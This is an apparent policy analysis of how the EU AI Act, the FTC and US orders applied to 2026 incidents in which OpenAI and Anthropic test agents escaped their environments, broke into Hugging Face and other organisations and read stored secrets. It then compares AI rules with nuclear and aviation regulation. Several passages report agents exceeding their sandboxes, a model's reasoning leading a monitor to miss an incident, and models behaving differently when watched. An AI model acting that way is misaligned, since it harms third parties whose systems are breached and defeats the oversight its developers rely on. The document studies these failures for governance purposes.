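| Enforcement | Not met before 2 August | Not met | Not met |

The AI Act bound the relevant companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because both provide general-purpose models in the EU. But in July the Commission could not yet demand information from them or fine them. It could still try to penalise a breach from before August later, though a company would probably challenge this in court.

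It is harder to judge whether the Act required the right controls. The companies' accounts suggest fairly ordinary precautions would have helped. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. When OpenAI repeated its test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, it found its models could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

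Article 55 doesn't mention either precaution. A careful provider would still isolate its tests, because the Code of Practice treats a model as a possible insider threat, but a less careful one could point to a safeguard that doesn't work. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

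In the June order, Trump gave agencies until 1 August, about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, to design the voluntary framework for early access. An earlier deadline would have made little difference, since early access concerns models that a developer intends to release. The instruction to prosecutors was little help without criminal intent. Developers didn't sign the Accord until late September.

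The AI RMF is the only one of the three that clearly covers testing, but in July it had little specific advice about agents. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA would have been more useful because they advise telling an agent what is outside its task, and Anthropic's instructions to Claude had not specified which systems were off limits. But the practices came too late, and a developer could have ignored them anyway.

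### Whether the AI Act covers tests before release

The incidents are the first serious test of the Act's reach, which lawyers and the Commission disagree about. In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), on the site Bot Mutiny, summarises the dispute.

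The case against the Commission runs like this:

1. The agents broke into other systems during tests, before the developers had released the models.
2. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.
3. An escape is not a release, because the developer has supplied the model to nobody.
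4. The Act's duties therefore did not apply to these models at the time.

The Commission relies on the duties of the companies that provide systemic-risk models:

1. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says include loss of control and cyber offence.
2. If a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, the consequences are no longer confined to testing.
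3. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.
4. The Act therefore becomes enforceable once the model has escaped.

The lawyers' first premise is mostly right. Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests it regularly runs before releasing a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of its incident. But another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part by reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data. If that model was already on sale in the EU in July, the exemption for work before release wouldn't cover it.

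Article 2(6) helps the companies less than Article 2(8), because a developer that tests a model in order to sell it isn't doing so solely for scientific research. OpenAI could make a better argument for its internal research model, although experiments on such models also help a company build its products.

The Act's exception to Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions fits a developer that deliberately tries out a product in the real world better than one whose agents unexpectedly reach the internet during a test. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these agents to leave the simulation.

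Scannell also has a good argument on the third premise. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means its developer has put it into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, which does not include breaking into another company.

The text also gives the Commission some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would have little effect if the duty applied only after release. Recital 97 in the preamble excuses models in purely internal use that affects nobody's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law, although they can't override an article.

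The Commission could also rely on its 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI built its internal model from the same run as one it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the internal model was already on the market. A court might not accept this argument, because the guidelines aren't binding and the two versions may behave very differently.

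The lawyers have the better reading when no similar model has been released. Article 2(8) is explicit, and the Commission's argument relies on effects in the EU, which the exemption doesn't mention. The Commission's case is much stronger when the developer already sells a close version of the model.

Even if the Commission won, its enforcement would not cover testing. One of its officials told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this view, the Act applies once an agent has escaped and caused an effect in the EU, so the Commission could punish a developer for poor containment but not inspect the containment beforehand. The prospect of a fine might still encourage developers to take more care.

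The Commission compares an escaped agent to a virus that gets out of a laboratory. The comparison exposes a weakness in the Act, because European biosafety rules apply before anything escapes. Laboratories must notify an authority before they first use a site for work with genetically modified micro-organisms.

### When the model is already on the market

The research exemption ends when a provider places a model on the EU market. Suppose a customer in Lyon uses a released systemic-risk model to run an office agent, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server while looking for a missing delivery note. The model's provider already has duties under Article 55, and the Commission can now use all its powers to enforce them.

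The exemption also doesn't cover tests on a released model, because it applies only to testing before release. A developer might object that it switches off safeguards for such tests and so isn't testing the version customers use. This objection is weak if the guidelines are right to treat both versions as the same model.

The Act still might not prevent the break-in at the supplier, because breaching one server is unlikely to count as a systemic risk and the high-risk rules don't cover an ordinary office agent. For released models, the Act therefore meets the timing condition, but its main weakness is now in meeting the control condition.

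### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

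The Commission sent requests to more than 30 providers, according to Cornelißen. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests were the Commission's first use of its new powers.

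At first it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission had not written to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In October, Euronews reported that both companies had received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had voluntarily provided insufficient.

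In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen listed three subjects: security, external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. She had given more detail on 9 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether providers run models in environments that the models can't break out of. This question concerns containment during testing, although a Commission official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase. The Commission may have decided that it can ask about a practice even if it has no power to punish it.

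Virkkunen gave those details to the Act's scientific panel, which the European Commission had called to a special meeting on loss of control, monitoring and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Euronews, the experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had not announced a finding that either company broke the Act.

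#### The threat of restriction or recall

On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

A recall would have had little effect on the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident, because no customer was using it. OpenAI isolated the model's weights itself. The Commission could try to restrict one of OpenAI's commercial models, but it would need to show a problem with that model or with OpenAI's compliance. A fine is a more realistic tool against poor containment.

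Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing to answer the Commission or misleading it is "finable on its own". This may be the Commission's firmest power at present, because it can penalise a false answer without first proving that the provider broke Article 55. A company could still argue that questions about pre-release tests are outside the Act.

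The AI Office would find it hard to check the answers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million records, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. If 40 officials each read one flagged record a minute for eight hours a day, they would need:

9,200,000 ÷ (40 × 480) ≈ 479 working days

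That is about two years of work, and one minute is far too short to review a test run that lasted ten hours or more. The AI Office therefore has to rely largely on the companies' own searches, or use AI to search, as Anthropic did. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market as well as questions.

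Enforcement also carries political risk. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. A large fine on an American AI developer could provoke a similar response.

Even a well-staffed regulator would be too slow to interrupt an agent. Constantin reports that much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours. The AI Office sent its first requests six weeks later. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. A regulator can prevent such an incident only by making sure beforehand that the developer's containment and monitoring work.

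### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US has no general federal law on AI safety, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) turned to consumer law. By 30 September it had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny summarises. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the demands also covered safeguards and privacy policies.

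Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic expected it might face significant costs and have to change how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, such as how safely a company tests its products. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

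This law binds the developers and has no exemption for testing, so it does better than the AI Act on timing. It is weaker on control because Congress wrote no rule for containing an agent. The FTC also has to connect the incidents to consumers. The direct victims were mostly other organisations, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident didn't affect its own customers' data. A misleading claim about safety would probably be easier to prove than an unfair practice.

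The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaches it. In data-security cases, these orders commonly require a security programme and regular outside assessments. An order that required a developer to isolate its test environments would meet all four conditions, but the FTC would have to win or settle a case first.

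A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face violated another existing law, California's computer crime statute. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The statute generally covers people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, so the case may depend on whether a company acts knowingly when its agents break in without instructions.

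### Whether the rules changed what companies did

OpenAI's reports to the EU are the best evidence that the AI Act already has some effect. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, and the Commission confirmed in September that the company had also filed a report about the Graz wiki. Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the internal model, so OpenAI could have used that argument to avoid reporting.

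The companies have also given European authorities more access. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and Anthropic agreed in June, shortly before access became compulsory. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that expects to need the Commission's goodwill has a reason to cooperate early, particularly if it is talking about recalls.

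Developers also adopted controls of the kind a regulator would want. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it tests them with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

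But the sequence of events suggests the companies had other reasons for most of this. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public when OpenAI disclosed its role, and would probably have kept looking for the culprit. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies disclosed their first incidents before the Commission's powers began. Meta also disclosed an incident, though it hasn't signed the Code of Practice.

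OpenAI also had its own reason to improve containment, because its agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on the company's systems. The company attributes its new safeguards to the incident and to the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. It would probably have strengthened its security whatever the law required.

Voluntary disclosure also has limits. Article 55 requires prompt reports, but Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed its report on the Graz wiki. Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership knew about the case weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

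The AI Act has probably changed what these companies tell European authorities much more than how they contain their agents. The developers had announced their main changes before the Commission asked about them in November. This assessment could change if the Commission orders a company to make changes it has resisted.

### Agents without an operator

The developers in these cases could find the agents, stop them and notify the victims. Other agents may have no operator whom their victims can identify. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff made the connection through their own investigation, and two of the organisations that Claude entered hadn't noticed an intrusion.

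Suppose someone rents a server with a stolen card, installs a downloaded model, tells an agent to earn money online and then disappears. The agent breaks into a furniture maker's web shop to collect customers' card numbers. The AI Act may class the missing person as a provider or deployer, but an authority can't question or fine somebody it can't find. The model's developer has no connection to the server. The hosting company can switch the server off, but the Act doesn't require it to look for such agents merely because it hosts them.

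Identity checks on cloud customers would make this kind of disappearance harder. Biden's unfinished rule would have covered only foreign customers. NIST's work on agent identity instead focuses on having an agent prove who runs it. A criminal's agent has no reason to identify its operator, but a bank or web shop could refuse to deal with agents that don't.

### Models that anyone can download

With an openly downloadable model, authorities know who the developer is, but the developer can't monitor people's copies, switch them off or add new safeguards to them.

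The AI Act can therefore influence such a model mainly before publication. Article 55 also applies to open models with systemic risk. If tests showed that a model could break into well-defended networks, the provider could withhold the weights and perhaps sell access from its own servers instead. The Commission can act against a provider that publishes without an adequate assessment.

People who download a model often have few duties under the Act. Removing its safeguards with a little extra training doesn't make someone a model provider, and a hobbyist who runs an agent for fun isn't a deployer. Computer crime laws still apply if the hobbyist intends to break into a system, but they are poorly suited to accidents.

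OpenAI expects open models to roughly match the capabilities of its July agents soon. A developer's monitoring and emergency stops will then protect only against agents on that developer's own servers. For agents running elsewhere, hosting companies and the owners of systems that an agent might enter are best placed to prevent harm. The June order's voluntary clearinghouse could help those owners regardless of who started the agent.

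## The comparison with nuclear energy and aviation

The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission began asking formal questions only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Nuclear and aviation regulators work in the opposite order, because a company needs their permission before it can run a reactor or carry passengers on a new type of aircraft. People who want stricter rules for AI therefore often cite these industries as models. Their argument runs roughly like this:

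1. Reactors and airliners can cause rare but severe harm.
2. Prior approval, independent inspection and shared incident reports made them safer.
3. AI can cause severe harm too.
4. Governments should therefore regulate AI in a similar way.

Few people would dispute the claim about reactors and airliners. The rest of the argument needs more care, and the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that methods developed for machines with known parts will work for software that learns.

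The best comparison is with nuclear power, although much of the debate concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about arms races and treaties. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objects that AI lacks the centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes of nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts the objection for weapons but argues that civilian reactors still offer useful lessons. This answers only part of the objection, because reactors also have physical constraints that downloadable AI models lack.

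### How a reactor gets its licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve a commercial reactor before a company can build and operate it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, which dates from July 2020, describes the traditional route:

1. The company submits a safety analysis report on the design, the site, possible accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them.
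2. NRC staff check the application against the regulations and write their own safety evaluation.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, reviews the application.
4. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit.
5. The company submits a final report on the finished design, which the staff and the committee review before the NRC issues an operating licence.

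The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show the NRC that the reactor is safe enough. The NRC then oversees the plant for as long as it exists.

British regulators ask for a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and some researchers now want AI developers to write them.

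The United States is speeding up its own reactor licensing under an executive order that Trump signed in May 2025. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly its most consequential in a generation. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that contested hearings often used to take years, but under an October rule most should take about a year and the simplest about six months. Licensing standards stay the same. In November the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Even six months would be a long wait for an AI developer, which may replace its best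 model sooner.

### Safety goals and defence in depth

In 1986 the NRC set two numerical goals for people who live near a nuclear plant. Their risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the first goal works out as:

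0.001 × (5 ÷ 10,000) = 5 in 10 million a year

The policy statement that contains these goals "was not a regulation", as the NRC notes, but it has influenced the agency's rules. No AI regulator has set a comparable goal for agents. A regulator would first need a baseline, such as how often human clerks make unauthorised payments, and would then have to decide how much better an agent should be.

Risk calculations for reactors can also be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's calculated risk of an accident was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but after recalculation it was twice as high.

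Engineers therefore also rely on *defence in depth*, several independent layers of protection that keep any single failure from leading to disaster. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes several different types of cooling system, with diesel generators in case the plant loses its main power.

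The layers protect a plant only if they don't all fail for the same reason. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators.

An AI developer can also build layers, such as an isolated test environment, limited permissions, a monitor and a person who can stop the test. But a monitor may share the agent's weaknesses and so fail to catch its mistakes. Anthropic's new monitors, for example, accepted a model's mistaken reasoning that it was in a simulation.

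### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with each government's declarations. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which decides how to respond. The agency can't force a country to admit inspectors. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

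The IAEA also works on reactor safety, where it has even less power. It publishes standards and sends experts to review plants when governments invite them, but it can't license a reactor or shut one down. National regulators do that. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" that could stop a dangerous training run are asking for a much stronger body than the IAEA.

### How aviation approves aircraft and learns from failures

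The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before the first test flight, and that a company must file a safety analysis report and a physical security plan with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds and operates a test reactor.

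AI law is weakest at the testing stage. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, most of which the AI Act probably exempts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats reactors and aircraft as secondary examples because an accident during their tests usually does more localised damage than an escaped pathogen or a toxic chemical. An agent that escapes onto the internet can reach computers anywhere, so the case for requiring permission before testing is arguably stronger for AI than for aircraft.

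The FAA can also act after certification. If it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair those aircraft, or to stop flying them.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Its staff visit the site, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview the people involved. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains that the board can't make rules, so the FAA issues new ones after an investigation. This separation is useful because the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. The NRC, by contrast, both investigates and regulates. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, it began a fire safety research programme that led to new rules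 in 1980.

Aviation also has a system for reporting near misses. NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it, and NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing the lesson. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an accidental violation that they report within ten days.

A similar system might have helped AI developers in 2026. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report when its staff first saw an agent reach the internet, Anthropic, Google and Meta could have had about eight more weeks to check whether their test environments were properly isolated.

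### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. The more serious the effect of a failure, the less likely it has to be:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
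| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure for catastrophic failures comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better than this, and they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the allowance equally gave each one a limit of:

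10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, and the FAA says it is not a target for the accident rate. Besides meeting the limit, the manufacturer must assume that any single failure will happen, however unlikely, and make sure that it doesn't cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a regulator used the same limit for AI agents, and all the agents in a country together worked 10 million hours a day. One type of catastrophic failure would then happen this often:

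10,000,000 × 365 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.65 times a year

If agents had a hundred such types of failure, each at the limit, there would be one catastrophe a day. The limit works for aviation partly because airliners fly far fewer hours than these agents would run. The number of agents can grow tenfold without any change in their design, so a regulator would have to track the total number of failures as well as the failure rate.

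#### How long a test would take

Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate. If the true rate is λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, a tester needs this probability to fall to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, or 3 billion hours, to complete the test. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

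AI developers have an advantage here because they can copy an agent. A million copies could finish the test in 3,000 hours, or about four months. But the result would be reliable only if the test closely resembled real use, including websites designed to trick the agent. A million copies repeating the same 500 tasks would soon reveal nothing new. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged during the test and afterwards. And because models sometimes behave differently when monitored, even a perfect test record might not predict what they do later.

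#### Why aviation also analyses the design

Aircraft manufacturers avoid most of this testing by analysing how an aircraft could fail. In a *fault tree*, engineers start with a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, they start with each component and work out what would happen if it failed.

For example, suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

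10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the limit and practical to check. Showing that one computer meets its own failure rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred computers could complete in about four months.

The calculation is correct only if the computers fail independently. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a lost power supply, the probability of losing both rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, leaking fluids, faulty sensors and design mistakes.

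This method is hard to apply to a learned model. The model has billions of parameters, but engineers didn't assign each one a function, so nobody can look up how often one fails or what would follow. When an agent uses a password it shouldn't, the model is usually doing what its training led it to do, and nothing has broken. A second copy would probably make the same mistake, so adding one as a backup gives little protection.

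Aviation has faced a milder version of this problem with ordinary software, which doesn't wear out like a pump. In 1998, a working group that advised the FAA warned that traditional techniques might not adequately cover complex, software-based systems. Manufacturers and the FAA therefore also use *development assurance*, in which engineers check the requirements, design and finished product for errors at each stage. Engineers can trace ordinary software back to a written requirement, but they can't do the same for a model's tendency to search old emails for passwords.

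According to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), it will be difficult for traditional safety cases to provide the certainty that nuclear applications require. In November 2026, the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute wrote to Britain's prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

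Engineers can still analyse the ordinary software around a model. They can check whether the bank's system would ever pay an account outside the approved list, even though they can't calculate how often the furniture maker's agent will misread an invoice. A regulator could demand evidence from such checks now, without waiting for a better science of models.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

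The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, some Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf while working for Boeing. Congress requires the programme, according to Good Morning America.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

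Democratic staff of a committee in the US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, blames both Boeing and the FAA:

- Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have led to closer scrutiny by the FAA.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would correct any malfunction, though most of them didn't know that MCAS existed.
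- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds.
- Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about that test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
- In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure".
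- FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

The investigators also reported that the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to flip two switches that cut power to the controls MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had saved the flight.

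Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, a product can pass every required check and still be unsafe, which is a good reason not to expect too much from a licence for AI.

But regulators could at least stop the aircraft from flying. China, the EU and Canada grounded it first, and the FAA followed three days after the second crash. It helped that they had their own regulators and didn't have to wait for the FAA, which was closest to Boeing. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months later. Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety emphasises that manufacturers must clearly document failure modes and pilot response times.

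The AI Act gives most providers of high-risk systems more freedom than Boeing had, since they make the final decision about their own compliance. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because Anthropic doesn't employ them, but they have no legal authority. A good AI inspector would need METR's independence and the legal power to take a product out of use, as the FAA can when it grounds aircraft.

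### Whether the argument carries over to AI

It is hard to measure how much regulation contributed to safety in aviation and nuclear power. Flying also became safer because of more reliable engines, better weather forecasts and flight simulators. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for statistics to show much about the effect of any one rule. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was licensed. The evidence is better for specific fixes that followed an investigation, such as the fire rules adopted after Browns Ferry, so it supports incident reporting and investigation more clearly than it supports licensing.

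Whether AI can cause comparable harm depends on the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* concludes that frontier AI is safety-critical in some uses, under a standard definition that covers systems whose failure could kill people or cause significant property damage. An agent that adjusts a power grid clearly meets that definition, but one that books business trips does not. The 2026 break-ins exposed data and credentials but caused no known deaths, and METR attributed the low risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited capabilities. The evidence therefore supports strict controls on dangerous uses and on the most capable models, but not on everything that uses AI.

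#### What the AI instruments already share

| Feature of nuclear and aviation regulation | EU AI Act | US executive orders | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before operation | No, except outside checks on some systems | No | No |
| Permission before risky tests | Rarely | No | No |
| Official figures for acceptable risk | No, providers set their own | No | No, organisations set their own |
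| Power to stop a product | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes for systemic-risk models, and for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No | No |
| Outside investigation | The Commission can appoint experts | No | No |

The AI Act has the most in common with nuclear and aviation law. Its recall power resembles an airworthiness directive, and outside bodies must check a few kinds of system, such as surgical robots, before they are sold. Under Article 60, providers also need an authority to approve their test plan before they test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, though the plan normally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. This requirement wouldn't have covered developers that believed their models were in a closed simulation.

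The June 2026 order lets officials examine a model before its release, but only if the developer agrees, and Trump ruled out any licensing requirement. NIST's guidance would help a company write something like a safety case, but the company doesn't have to show it to anyone.

None of the three has an equivalent of nuclear liability law, which typically requires a plant's operator to carry insurance and to pay for an accident even if a supplier's part failed. Under a similar rule, the sawmill that cut €3,000 of oak for an agent would know whom to sue, even if nobody could find the message that caused the mistake.

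### Proposals for a licence or an international agency

OpenAI made the best-known proposal. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Later that month, he and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict how companies release their systems.

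More recent proposals often rely on controlling computer chips, much as nuclear agencies track uranium. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and inspectors can count the chips. According to Hatz, researchers who support this approach acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that chip controls can't recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

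A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", borrows from nuclear deterrence. It assumes that countries could attack each other's AI infrastructure, and that this threat would discourage any of them from trying to dominate with superintelligence. The proposal needs no international agency, but it doesn't make an ordinary company's agents safer.

In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he wants countries to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

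- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

These are closer to aviation's incident reports and outside checks than to a reactor licence, because none of them requires permission before a developer trains or tests a model. Burnham said that the UK AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards. His government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks take too long, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law of its own.

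Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Nuclear history suggests this could be difficult. In 1946 the US proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. According to one study in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China might see an AI agreement the same way if the agreement preserved the current American lead.

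#### The case for permission before testing

The best argument for a licence is that it requires a check before anything goes wrong. Regulators asked about the break-in at Hugging Face weeks after it ended, and only a check beforehand could have caught in time the security flaw in the test environment.

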